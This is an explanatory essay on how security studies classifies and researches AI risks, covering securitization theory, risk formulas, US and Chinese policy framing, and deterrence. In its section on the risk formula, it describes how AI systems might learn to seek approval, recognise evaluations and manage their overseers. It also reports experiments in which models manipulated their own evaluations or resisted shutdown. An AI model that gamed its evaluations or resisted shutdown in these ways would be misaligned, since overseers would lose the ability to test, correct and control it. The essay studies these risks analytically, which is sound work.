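# AI Risks in Security Studies: Teaching, Research and Gaps in Expertise

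## What do security scholars study, and what makes a threat "non-traditional"?

Security studies is the part of international relations that covers war, organised violence and threats to states, societies and people. Universities also teach it as international security or strategic studies, and many of its students later work in ministries, think tanks or the armed forces. The field began studying artificial intelligence only recently, and scholars disagree about whether to treat AI as a "traditional" or a "non-traditional" threat. Both labels come from an argument, now more than forty years old, over what the field should study.

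### War and the bomb

In *The Renaissance of Security Studies* (1991), Stephen Walt, then a political scientist at the University of Chicago, defined the field narrowly as "the study of the threat, use, and control of military force". Scholars who accept this definition study what makes the use of force more likely, what it does to people and states, and how governments prepare for war, prevent it or fight it. They also tend to prefer causes that a government can change, such as the size of an arsenal, over those it can't, such as the number of great powers in the world. "Traditional" security refers to this narrow sense of the term, the defence of states against military attack by other states.

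The field in this form grew up around nuclear weapons. Before the Second World War, soldiers and historians did most of the thinking about strategy. Buzan and Hansen's 2009 history of the field, *The Evolution of International Security Studies*, describes how civilians took over much of this work after 1945. Strategic bombing had already required people who understood an enemy's economy, and no general had practised nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening ruinous retaliation. Economists, physicists, mathematicians and psychologists joined the field to study how a state could get any political use out of nuclear weapons when every exchange risked catastrophe.

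Walt dates this "Golden Age" from 1955 to 1965. Much of its best work came from think tanks such as the RAND Corporation, which had close ties to the US Defense Department. The strategists there had almost no evidence to study, because governments kept the relevant facts secret and nuclear weapons had been used in war only against Japan. So they reasoned from first principles, often with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what the other side chooses.

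Walt belongs to this tradition but criticizes its early books for offering little evidence for their recommendations. They also took Soviet hostility as given, and focused on how to make a threat of retaliation believable without examining why an opponent would want to attack. The boom ended in the mid-1960s. The remaining theoretical questions looked insoluble, the Vietnam War made the subject unfashionable on campus, and the founders' protégés had mostly become consultants and officials rather than academics, so a large second generation of professors was slow to appear.

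### The dispute over widening

Barry Buzan, a scholar of international relations, wanted a broader idea of security. In *People, states and fear*, first published in 1983, he argued that "security" was a better starting point than "power", which strategists used, or "peace", which their critics used, because it took in most of what both camps had noticed. Any claim about security needs what he called a referent object, the thing to be kept safe. For most Cold War writers, that was the state. Buzan pointed out that a state protects its citizens but can also threaten them, and he did not think a general rule could remove this tension.

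Buzan also wanted scholars to look beyond military threats, and the first edition of his book added economic, political and ecological ones. The second edition, in 1991, had five sectors, which he kept in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), written with Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, lists them as military, political, economic, societal and environmental. The political sector concerns the stability and legitimacy of a state's institutions, and the economic sector concerns access to resources, finance and markets. The societal sector covers the survival of a group's identity, such as its language or religion, and the environmental sector covers the natural systems that people depend on.

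Buzan and Hansen call it a myth that the end of the Cold War caused security studies to widen, since wideners had laid the groundwork in print during the 1980s. Later events did help the wideners, because civil wars, HIV/AIDS and Western alarm about immigration were hard to fit into a field organised around the Soviet threat.

In reply, Walt granted that non-military problems deserve sustained attention and that military power does not guarantee anyone's well-being. But he argued that if poverty, AIDS and drug abuse count as security problems, then so do pollution, child abuse and recessions, and a field that studies all of them has lost its "intellectual coherence". He thought widening the field would also make these problems harder to solve. He added that the danger of war remained, so scholars would be irresponsible to neglect it.

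Walt's charge about coherence is stronger than his other one, since he gives no example of a problem that became harder to solve because somebody called it a security problem. Wæver, though on the other side of the debate, shared the concern about coherence. In his 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization*, he complained that adding one referent object after another stretches security until it covers "the whole social and political agenda". Wæver worked with Buzan at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, which is why people call their approach the Copenhagen School. Walt kept the field coherent by defining it by its subject, military force, while Wæver proposed to define it by whether people treat a problem as urgent, as a threat to a political community's survival, and as grounds for measures that would otherwise be unacceptable. On that view a financial collapse could qualify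 as a security problem in principle, and a minor border skirmish might not.

Both sides continued through the 1990s. Traditional research shifted its main concern from superpower rivalry to the spread of nuclear weapons, while the wideners built up their own conferences and doctoral programmes. Environmental security was outside the mainstream in the early 1980s, but Buzan and Hansen find it hard to imagine anyone excluding it now. The split is partly geographical. According to Baele and Thomson, the Copenhagen theory never gained much of a following in the United States. Croft, in *European non traditional security theory*, describes it and its European rivals as frameworks that lecturers use across the continent. What students learn to call a security problem therefore depends a good deal on where they study.

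### Non-traditional security

In Southeast Asia, the wider view of security entered official language. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and China adopted a joint declaration on "non-traditional security issues" in 2002, and the phrase has since spread through the region's diplomatic documents. Its best-known academic proponent is Mely Caballero-Anthony, who heads a centre on the subject at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore.

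*Beyond Securitization* (Caballero-Anthony and Gong, 2020) describes non-traditional security as a compromise between "comprehensive security" and "human security". Many post-colonial Asian governments had long used comprehensive security, which includes economic and social problems but still aims to protect the state. From the mid-1990s, advocates of human security put individuals first and pointed out that the state is sometimes the source of the danger. Non-traditional security aims to protect both the state and its people, because an insecure state cannot protect anyone.

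The RSIS definition covers challenges to the survival and well-being of peoples and states that arise mainly from non-military sources. NTS-Asia's *About Non-Traditional security* gives examples that range from climate change and infectious disease to food shortages and people smuggling, and lists characteristics that such threats have in common:

- The threat crosses borders, in its origins as well as its effects.
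- It does not stem from competition between states or from shifts in the balance of power.
- It can cause social and political instability, as scarce resources and irregular migration do.
- The damage is often difficult to reverse or repair, as with climate change.
- National solutions are often inadequate, so governments have to cooperate regionally or more widely.
- People need protection as well as the state, and that includes their well-being and dignity.

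NTS-Asia's criteria are looser than a strict test. They link instability specifically to scarcity and migration, and irreversible damage to climate change, so a threat can presumably count as non-traditional without involving both. Classification depends mainly on the conditions about borders, rivalry between states, the limits of national action and the safety of people.

Pandemics are a standard example of a non-traditional threat. In 2003, infected travellers carried SARS, a severe respiratory disease, between countries. No government had spread it to harm a rival, and none could keep it out by acting alone. In 2007, ASEAN, China, Japan and South Korea began a joint programme on emerging infectious diseases. Caballero-Anthony and Gong record that, at the height of the SARS outbreak, the Chinese premier Wen Jiabao described a threat to both the people and the state, saying that the people's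 health and security were at stake, along with China's national interest and international image. They also cite the Ebola outbreak of 2014 and 2015, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, as evidence that a non-military problem can be as destructive as a war.

The UN Security Council had taken up disease earlier, partly for the more traditional reason that it endangered troops. Caballero-Anthony and Gong read its Resolution 1308, from 2000, as recognising HIV/AIDS as a threat to international peace and security, but the concern they cite from the text is the health of UN peacekeepers and their support staff.

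This scheme classifies threats more by their origin than by the harm they do. A virus that spreads by accident is a non-traditional threat. If one state released the same virus to weaken another, the threat would no longer count as non-traditional, because it would come from rivalry between states, even though the harm would be the same. Responses to non-traditional threats can still involve the military. Manila Bulletin's *Non-traditional security issues are trans-border, existential threats* (2022) reports that Caballero-Anthony's remedies include the humanitarian use of military force, alongside social and economic measures and cooperation among nations.

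### How an issue becomes a security issue

A list of characteristics does not explain why governments treat one disease as a national emergency and leave another to the health ministry. Wæver's answer was securitization, the process by which someone presents an issue as an existential threat and an audience accepts exceptional measures against it. He took the idea from the philosophy of language. Some sentences do something instead of describing something: a person who says "I promise" has thereby promised. Wæver argued that "security" works in the same way when an official utters it, because the official is claiming a special right to use whatever means are necessary. The full process, as he, Buzan and de Wilde set it out in 1998, runs like this:

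1. A speaker, whom they call the securitizing actor, declares that something is a threat. The speaker is usually a political leader, a government, a bureaucracy or a pressure group.
2. The speaker names a referent object whose survival is in danger, such as the state or the nation.
3. An audience accepts the claim or rejects it. Until it accepts, there is only a "securitizing move", and such moves can fail.
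4. With the audience's acceptance, the authorities take exceptional measures, which break rules they would otherwise have to obey.

In an epidemic, the speaker might be a prime minister, the referent object the population, and the exceptional measure a compulsory quarantine. Caballero-Anthony and Gong argue that public acceptance matters even where the government is not a liberal democracy, because a quarantine depends on people complying. Most issues are never securitized. Some are private matters that the state does not deal with, and others are handled through ordinary politics, with debates and budgets. Securitization takes an issue out of ordinary politics, and "desecuritization" brings it back.

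Securitizing an issue does not show that the threat is real. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016) treat an issue's status as a security matter as something that a speaker and an audience produce together. One of their examples is George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use. A grave danger may therefore go unsecuritized for years if nobody with authority speaks up or nobody believes them.

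The audience is the weakest part of securitization theory. The theory's founders hardly specified who the audience is, or how a researcher could tell that it has accepted anything. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka discuss the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win over the public but got Parliament's agreement, so it is unclear whether the threat was securitized. One reply is to separate moral support from a formal mandate, and to look for whichever audience can authorise the policy. Another is to distinguish several audiences (popular, elite, technocratic and scientific), each with its own expectations of a convincing case.

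Other critics object to the emphasis on speech, and Buzan and Hansen report two versions of this objection. The first is that police forces and border agencies can turn migration into a security matter through databases and daily routine, without anyone making a dramatic announcement. The second is that some people cannot safely speak about what threatens them, so a researcher who listens for declarations will miss them. In parts of Africa, describing HIV/AIDS as a danger to society cast infected people as the threat and kept them from seeking treatment.

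That last example bears on a disagreement between the Copenhagen scholars and their Asian readers over whether securitization is a good thing. Wæver distrusted it because those in power can always try to use it to gain control over an issue, and he generally preferred to see problems return to ordinary politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) takes a similar view and stresses responses that escape legal and political control. Caballero-Anthony and Gong see securitization as a step towards legitimacy and public support that gets problems such as haze or epidemics onto governments' agendas, though they think the work must now move on to building the capacity to deal with them. The two views are partly compatible, because the same quarantine can save lives and give a government powers that it is slow to give up.

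### Terms for AI and weapons

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is general-purpose if it can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software and answering scientific questions. The risks fall into three kinds. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to help them make a weapon. In military use, an AI system may fail when an armed force relies on it, or may speed up a confrontation until it escalates further than either side intended. Loss of control is when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is very difficult or impossible.

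CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or hazards. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack and transmit decisions about nuclear weapons. These systems include early-warning satellites and the radio links that carry orders to submarines.

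## Is AI a traditional or a non-traditional security issue?

AI as a whole is neither a traditional nor a non-traditional security issue. Both labels describe threats, and AI is a technology that contributes to many different threats, so it makes more sense to classify each risk separately. Some risks are still hard to classify, mainly because private companies build most of the technology and people can use the same model for harmless and harmful purposes.

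### Testing AI against the criteria

Military AI is easy to classify as a traditional security issue because it fits Walt's narrow definition of the field. The main worries are also familiar. *Converging Risks* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when the officer Stanislav Petrov disregarded a warning from a faulty satellite system. With AI in the warning chain, an officer in Petrov's position might have less time to decide and no way to trace why the system raised the alarm. But since the 1950s, strategists have studied the risk that one nuclear power will misread another.

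Misuse by individuals mostly fits the non-traditional criteria. A gang that uses a model to write ransomware can attack hospitals in ten countries, has no stake in the balance of power, and is beyond the reach of any single police force. Accidents in civilian systems and loss of control fit for similar reasons, and the damage from loss of control might also be impossible to reverse.

| Risk | Where it starts | Role of rivalry between states | Closest category |
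|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Armed forces | Central | Traditional |
| Misuse | Criminals, terrorists, lone users | None, unless a state sponsors them | Non-traditional |
| Accidents | Companies, public agencies and their software | Indirect, through haste | Non-traditional, outside the armed forces |
| Loss of control | An AI system and its developers | Indirect, through haste | Non-traditional, with reservations |

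The reservations come from the rule that a non-traditional threat does not stem from competition between states. FAS describes a "race to the bottom" in which fear of falling behind pushes armed forces and developers to deploy systems before testing them properly. If a system escaped control after a rushed deployment, rivalry between states would be among the causes, even though no state wanted the result.

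Classifying a threat by its origin also requires knowing where it came from. States often work through contractors, criminal proxies and volunteer hackers, and commercially available AI tools make it easier for them to deny involvement. NotPetya, destructive malware that Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, began in 2017 as an act of interstate conflict but then spread by itself, much like an epidemic, and disrupted organisations far beyond its original target. A government under such an attack may have to respond well before it knows which category the attack belongs to.

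Private development makes AI especially hard to classify as a traditional security issue. Cold War strategists could assume that governments owned the weapons they wrote about. Companies now build many of the most advanced AI systems and sell them worldwide, while the state remains responsible for national security. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over the company's rules for using its models. A manufacturer of nuclear warheads would be unlikely to set such conditions. Militaries now also target civilian infrastructure, as Iran did with Amazon data centres in 2026.

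Dual use, meaning that the same thing has peaceful and harmful applications, is an older problem that AI makes worse. Arms controllers can't count dangerous AI models the way they count missiles, because the danger depends on the user. The same model may help a biologist analyse a dataset and help someone else with a harmful experiment.

### Three views of what AI is

People who agree on the criteria can still reach different answers because they disagree about what kind of thing AI is. FAS sorts the debate into three camps, drawing on workshops with more than 300 participants. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the work.

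The "mirage" camp regards AI as an overhyped product, comparable to cryptocurrencies or to earlier AI booms that ended in disappointment. Its members worry about fraud, wasted investment and officials who buy systems that don't work. On this view, AI hardly needs a place in security studies, because procurement rules and consumer protection can deal with most of these harms.

The "normal technology" camp sees AI as a powerful technology that, like electricity, changes society slowly because factories and ministries have to reorganise around it first. On this view, people and institutions remain the actors, and the traditional and non-traditional categories still work fairly well because each risk can be classified by who is using the system. For example, an army's use of AI is a traditional security issue, while a fraudster's is a non-traditional one.

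The "autonomous power" camp expects AI systems that pursue their own objectives and may escape human control, possibly within years. Neither category clearly covers such systems. Traditional security assumes the opponent is a state, and non-traditional security mostly assumes there is no opponent, only a disease, a drought or a criminal. Members of this camp sometimes compare AI to a pandemic, which would suggest the non-traditional label, but unlike a virus, an AI system of this kind might study a health ministry's plans and work around them.

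FAS relies mainly on the second and third views when it discusses global risk, which seems right. By May 2026 frontier models could write and debug software and analyse technical literature, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their generality is an illusion. The mirage camp's warnings about bad procurement and investment bubbles still hold, since both can occur even when a technology is capable.

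### The risk formula, and where it breaks down

To compare such different dangers, FAS uses a formula that is common in American security agencies:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, and FAS breaks it down into intent × capability. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let a threat through, and consequence means the resulting damage. Because risk is the product of these terms, halving any one of them halves the risk, and a threat that meets no vulnerability does no harm. In one of FAS's examples, polio vaccination left the virus in existence but made so many people immune that the risk fell sharply.

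FAS calls the formula a heuristic because the terms are not really independent, as attackers study defences and adapt to them. AI complicates the formula further by affecting all three terms at once. It can make attackers more capable, add opaque components to the systems they attack, and shorten the time available to contain the damage.

With an AI system that acts by itself, the first two terms start to merge. Normally the threat comes from outside and the vulnerability is the defender's own. In the scenario that worries the autonomous power camp, the defender's weaknesses create the attacker:

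- Developers train a system on a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as high ratings from evaluators. The system may learn to pursue approval at the expense of accuracy.
- Testing may miss the fault. Some models can recognise when they are under evaluation, and training that rewards passing the test may teach a system to manage its overseers.
- Operators then give the system passwords, memory and access to other software, because it is of little use without them.

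The result resembles an insider threat, an employee with valid credentials and bad intentions, except that the organisation has produced the intentions itself. We can express this by treating threat as a function of vulnerability, so that risk = T(V) × V × C. Better training and tighter access controls would then reduce risk in two ways, by closing a gap and by making an adversary less likely to arise.

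There is disagreement over how far this describes real systems. In controlled experiments, models with broad goals have manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of these experiments used artificial settings and prompts that invited such behaviour. The experiments show that models can act this way, which is reason enough for security planners to consider the possibility, but they don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

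### How AI became a security issue in the United States

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied how speakers in the United States present AI as a security matter. They collected 25 "speech acts", meaning public texts by people or bodies with the standing to shape opinion. The sources were US government institutions, technical and scientific organisations, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", starting with codes based on securitization theory and adding others after a first reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

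The texts analysed discuss AI as a security matter in two ways. Threat-based language names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk-based language describes harms that might arise from many sources and calls for precaution and regulation. Co-occurrence counts separate the two fairly clearly. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times, while "adversary" appeared with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

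Two official US documents differ in how much they emphasize regulation and militarization. In President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. Two of the 25 texts, including a 2024 State Department speech, did not treat AI as a security matter.

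Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells identify several influences on how AI is framed as a security issue. Rivalry with China and the mandates of defence bodies encourage threat-based language. Administrative agencies that already have regulatory tools tend to treat the same worries as a matter of risk management. Scientists mostly speak of danger to humanity as a whole. An exception is the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay presents China as the rival and the "free world" as what needs protecting. The researchers also found more threat language under the first Trump administration than under Biden, but they had too few texts to draw a conclusion.

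The researchers see drawbacks in both approaches. Threat-based securitization can divert money to strategic projects, bypass normal decision-making and intensify a race. In 2024, for instance, a congressional advisory commission on China recommended a programme to build artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches humans at most intellectual tasks), modelled on the Manhattan Project. Risk-based securitization can leave people with a permanent, vague sense of insecurity. The researchers prefer the risk-based approach, as a step towards handling AI through ordinary politics.

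The contrast between institutions is believable but a little unsurprising, since a national security commission is set up to write about adversaries. The bigger limitation is that the study counts words in speakers' texts, which reveals little about whether an audience accepted their claims.

### One sentence, step by step

The most famous public statement on AI risk shows why the audience matters. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

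The speakers were scientists and company leaders, which departs from Wæver's model because none of them could claim special powers for the state. The referent object was humanity, and the existential threat was extinction. The audience is harder to identify because the sentence has no stated addressee, though "global priority" suggests governments.

In the theory's terms, the statement was a securitizing move that its audience accepted only partly, at best. Five months later, Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells regard such a duty as normal politics, comparable to the rules for medicines and aircraft. That is debatable, because the order based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Either way, the duty fell far short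 of what governments do about a danger they believe could kill everyone, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based because it refers to extinction and nuclear war. There is about as good a case for calling it risk-based, since it is about mitigating a risk and contains no mention of an enemy or call for exceptional measures. It also compares AI risk to both a non-traditional security issue, pandemics, and a traditional one, nuclear war.

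### When the threat is to everyone

Buzan and Wæver use the term "macrosecuritization" for treating something as a threat to a group larger than the state, up to all of humanity, so that many smaller security concerns are grouped under it. The political scientist Nathan Sears applied the idea to dangers that could end civilisation. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centred on human survival, and in his 2023 dissertation he examined why states so rarely adopt one.

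Sears argued that consensus or rivalry among the great powers is the central factor in whether macrosecuritization succeeds, according to the abstract reproduced in the online post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. There is no world government to act for humanity, so the strongest states have to agree. When they are rivals, each tends to see the danger mainly as something the other side might exploit, and puts its own power first.

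Sears examined cases from the 1940s onwards, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. The early attempt to put atomic energy under international control is a good example of the mechanism. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs once an inspection system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Both governments said publicly that the weapon endangered mankind, yet within a few years the Soviet Union had it too.

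Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report a further reason from Buzan and Wæver. Nations and civilisations hold together partly because they can define themselves against an outsider, and humanity has none. An AI system with its own goals might eventually become that outsider, but it would then be late to start negotiating. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarises a later article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, which builds on Sears and adds that when nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they were an existential threat at all. The article suggests that the same may be true of AI, and the disagreement between the three camps supports this.

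Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less pessimistic than Sears. They argue that a state acting for selfish reasons can protect everyone else by accident. If Washington forces AI companies to guard their models against Chinese theft, it also keeps those models away from terrorists. If it makes developers stop their models from helping with biological weapons, people in other countries are safer too. They point out that states first gave up biological weapons programmes out of national interest and negotiated a treaty afterwards. But they accept that self-interest can also lead to conflict, since a state that expects a rival to gain an unbeatable lead in AI might bomb the rival's data centres.

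This is a fair correction to Sears. He looked for extraordinary action on humanity's behalf, so he could count a case as a failure even if self-interested policies reduced the danger. For AI, then, the important question is which danger governments fear most. Rivals have a common interest if they fear terrorists with pathogens or AI systems nobody controls, but fear of each other doesn't give them one.

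Another question is who would speak for humanity. In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's article of the same main title, Hobson and Corry (2023) credit him with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk. They ask in their subtitle whether the idea would safeguard humanity or globalise power.

### Does security talk make AI less safe?

Khlaaf and West (2025) raise a different objection, based on engineering standards. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used talk of an arms race and existential risk to replace strict safety methods with weak ones. They call this "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

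The starting point is nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civilian reactors, helped found the formal analysis of risk. He separated the job of experts, who estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would kill, from that of a democratic society, which decides how much of that risk it will tolerate. For nuclear power, Starr suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, equal to the ordinary risks of daily life. Engineers can then design systems to meet a numerical limit. On one common scale, the strictest level allows a protective system to fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

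Nobody has set such thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that companies have set their own instead, and have borrowed terms from safety engineering while changing their meaning. A "safety case", for example, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI developers have applied the term to claims such as a model not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a probability or defining catastrophe. Khlaaf and West fear that military buyers will mistake such claims for real safety cases. They cite a Pentagon task force on generative AI that assessed general capabilities, where they would have expected tests for specific military uses. The task force ended with the creation of a new unit for rapid experimentation. The US Navy's chief information officer, by contrast, had warned that commercial models were "not recommended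 for operational use cases".

The second half of their charge concerns democracy, because if companies choose the thresholds, they decide how many deaths are acceptable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) supports the related point that once a policy choice becomes a question of national survival, there is much less room to deliberate over it. Major AI companies used national security language heavily when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan.

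Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not write their argument about accidental benefits as an answer to Khlaaf and West, but it is the best available reply. Security framing can raise standards as well as lower them, for instance through rules that make companies protect their models from theft or restrict dangerous biological knowledge. These rules might have taken much longer to pass as consumer protection. The argument answers the democratic half of the objection less well, since an emergency measure can be both useful and unaccountable.

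Khlaaf and West's argument is strongest for systems with a defined job, such as software that recommends targets. Established methods apply to these systems, and haste does not justify skipping them. Their argument is weaker for loss of control, which they largely dismiss as speculative. A failure rate of one in 10,000 is meaningful for a shutdown valve with decades of records, but no comparable records exist for autonomous AI, so requiring a failure rate may in effect exclude loss of control from the assessment. They also group together people who want very different policies. Some who warn of existential risk want faster military adoption, but others, such as the scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, have called for international governance.

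### China and Singapore

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the argument over the two terms takes another form in China. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) compared official AI policy texts from China, the European Union and the United States between 2023 and 2025. They measured which terms tend to appear near "safety", using a score that is 0 when two terms appear together no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they only ever appear together. The highest-scoring term was "health" in the EU (0.517), "robustness" in the United States (0.383) and "stability" in China (0.242). They conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things: a product to certify in the EU, a system to make reliable in the United States, and an infrastructure that must not disturb social order in China.

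The American result is much less reliable than it looks. The researchers counted terms in overlapping windows of 15 words, and "robustness" appears in exactly 15 of the American windows, the number that a single use of the word would produce. The results for "stability" in the Chinese texts and "health" in the European ones are based on more occurrences. The merging of safety with security is also partly due to the Chinese language, and would appear in a Chinese text on almost any subject.

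Other Chinese documents support the same conclusion, however. Xi Jinping's "holistic" concept of national security, which he announced in 2014, explicitly includes both traditional and non-traditional security, and official lists of its fields now include AI as a separate field, alongside the military, the economy and ecology. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China published in 2023, covers all the risks in this section. It calls for states to be prudent with military AI, for joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminal groups, and for AI to remain under human control.

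At the end of 2020, China's education authorities made national security studies a "first-level discipline", the top rank for a subject in the country's degree system, and placed it in a new interdisciplinary category. Chinese students can therefore take a degree in a field that uses the party's concept of security as its framework and treats military and non-military threats as one subject from the start. China has no real equivalent of the long Western dispute over widening the definition of security, but the state has largely decided what counts as a security problem.

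Singapore also defines security broadly, but it divides responsibility among institutions. Its doctrine of Total Defence has six pillars: military, civil, economic, social, psychological and, since 2019, digital. The pillars are based on which part of national life has to withstand an attack, so the distinction between traditional and non-traditional threats matters little. Deepfakes and AI-assisted hacking would presumably come under the digital pillar. The armed forces, which created a Digital and Intelligence Service in 2022, handle military uses of AI, while the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a civilian regulator, publishes voluntary guidance for companies on using AI responsibly. Much of what other countries debate as AI security is therefore a matter of ordinary regulation in Singapore.

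## What does security research on AI cover, and what does it neglect?

Security scholars who study AI mostly write about armed forces and rivalry between the great powers. They have written much less about AI systems that escape human control, or about people who use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, although nobody has measured the gap properly. The gap exists partly because most of this work relies on the field's older theories, which are about states that threaten each other.

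### What the reviews found

*AI Technologies and International Relations*, Bode's literature review in the *RUSI Journal*, identifies four established themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Much of this work applies existing concepts from international relations. In newer work, scholars rethink what technology is, look beyond the idea of an AI arms race, and examine more closely which actors matter. Closer attention to actors seems overdue, given how much of the technology private companies control.

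Baele and Bukhari divide the subject differently in *Charting AI IR*, the introduction to a 2024 forum in *International Studies Review*. They sort the literature into war, international law and norms, and strategy. War gets the most attention. Scholars can already see AI's effects on the battlefield, for example in selecting targets or steering drones, but they are much less sure about its effects on strategy. Research on law and norms is largely about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Baele and Bukhari call the diplomatic effort to restrict these weapons "insufficient and almost fruitless".

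Strategy scholars disagree about how much it matters to be first. Some fear that the first state to use AI in high-level analysis will gain a decisive advantage and become more aggressive. Others, including Michael Horowitz, reply that AI spreads too quickly through civilian industry for any lead to last. Baele and Bukhari conclude that AI has so far widened existing gaps and rivalries without overturning the international system. That was a fair reading in 2023, when they seem to have written it, but AI models have improved a great deal since.

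Whyte, Cuomo and Jensen, writing in the same forum as Baele and Bukhari, warn that the field is repeating a mistake it made with cyber conflict. Early writers on that subject predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" by reasoning from what the technology could do, with little evidence of what states did with it. The three expect the effects of AI to depend more on the institutions that adopt it than on the technology.

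In *War and peace in the age of AI*, Valerie Sticher also finds that most research focuses on the military realm. She focuses instead on information, and expects decision-makers to end up with better knowledge of what their adversaries intend and do, despite the current worry about disinformation. Because uncertainty shapes so much of how states treat each other, this would change international politics even if weapons stayed the same.

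No one appears to have counted the articles in the field's main journals by topic. *Data Science in Military Decision-Making* (2024) comes closest, with a review of 158 peer-reviewed articles on one part of the subject. Social scientists in this sample wrote a good deal about risks, while researchers in the formal sciences hardly addressed them. The review's conclusion that policymakers get too pessimistic a picture doesn't follow, since a count of articles can't show which ones policymakers read. But the split is a problem, because the researchers who best understand how these systems fail rarely write about the consequences.

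### The security dilemma and the offence-defence balance

In a security dilemma, a state arms to protect itself, and its neighbours arm in response because they can't be sure that protection is its only purpose. Everyone may end up less safe, even if nobody wanted a war. AI probably makes this worse, because models are harder to count than missiles and a rival can't easily tell how good they are.

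Bahcecik's *Security Politics and Artificial Intelligence* describes a nuclear version by the scholar James Johnson, in which Russia and China come to suspect that American AI can find their hidden nuclear weapons by sifting through surveillance data. In a crisis, they might then prefer to use the weapons rather than lose them, even if the AI doesn't actually work. The scenario also complicates Sticher's argument, because better information about an adversary's forces can make a first strike more tempting.

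Scholars disagree about whether all this amounts to an arms race, but the two sides have much the same worries. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, an article listed on the *Texas National Security Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence* page, argues that this is not an arms race. But it also warns that military competition could speed up warfare and weaken human control over it, and that even the perception of a race could lead competitors to cut corners.

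The offence-defence balance describes whether attacking is easier than defending at a given level of technology. When attack is easier, the security dilemma is more dangerous, because waiting is risky. Writers on AI often consider applications one at a time, such as clearing sea mines with autonomous systems or overwhelming air defences with drone swarms, and ask whether each helps the attacker or the defender. They usually find some that help each side.

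Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe took a more useful approach in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) by asking how the balance changes as both sides invest more. They argued that in some kinds of conflict, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. In a ground war, for example, a defender with few troops leaves gaps in the line that a somewhat larger attacking force can exploit. Once both armies are big enough for the defender to hold the whole front, further growth favours the defender.

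Their other main case is software. A simplified version goes like this. A program has N flaws. Attacker and defender search for them independently, each finds any given flaw with probability p, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can only use a flaw that it has found and the defender has missed, so:

Expected number of usable flaws = N × p × (1 − p)

If there are 100 flaws, and attacker and defender each have a 10% chance of finding any given one, the attacker can expect to find 9 that the defender has missed. At 50% the number rises to 25, but at 90% it falls back to 9, because the defender also finds about 90 of the flaws. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, the world could therefore become more dangerous before it becomes safer.

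The argument depends heavily on its assumptions. Defenders often repair flaws slowly, many users never install the repair, and the two sides may not have equally good tools. A hospital that runs ten-year-old software stays vulnerable however good the best defenders become. The argument still helps correct the idea that a technology has one fixed effect on the balance between attackers and defenders.

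### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known attempt to apply deterrence theory to advanced AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). The first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, might dominate all the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's Mutual Assured Destruction.

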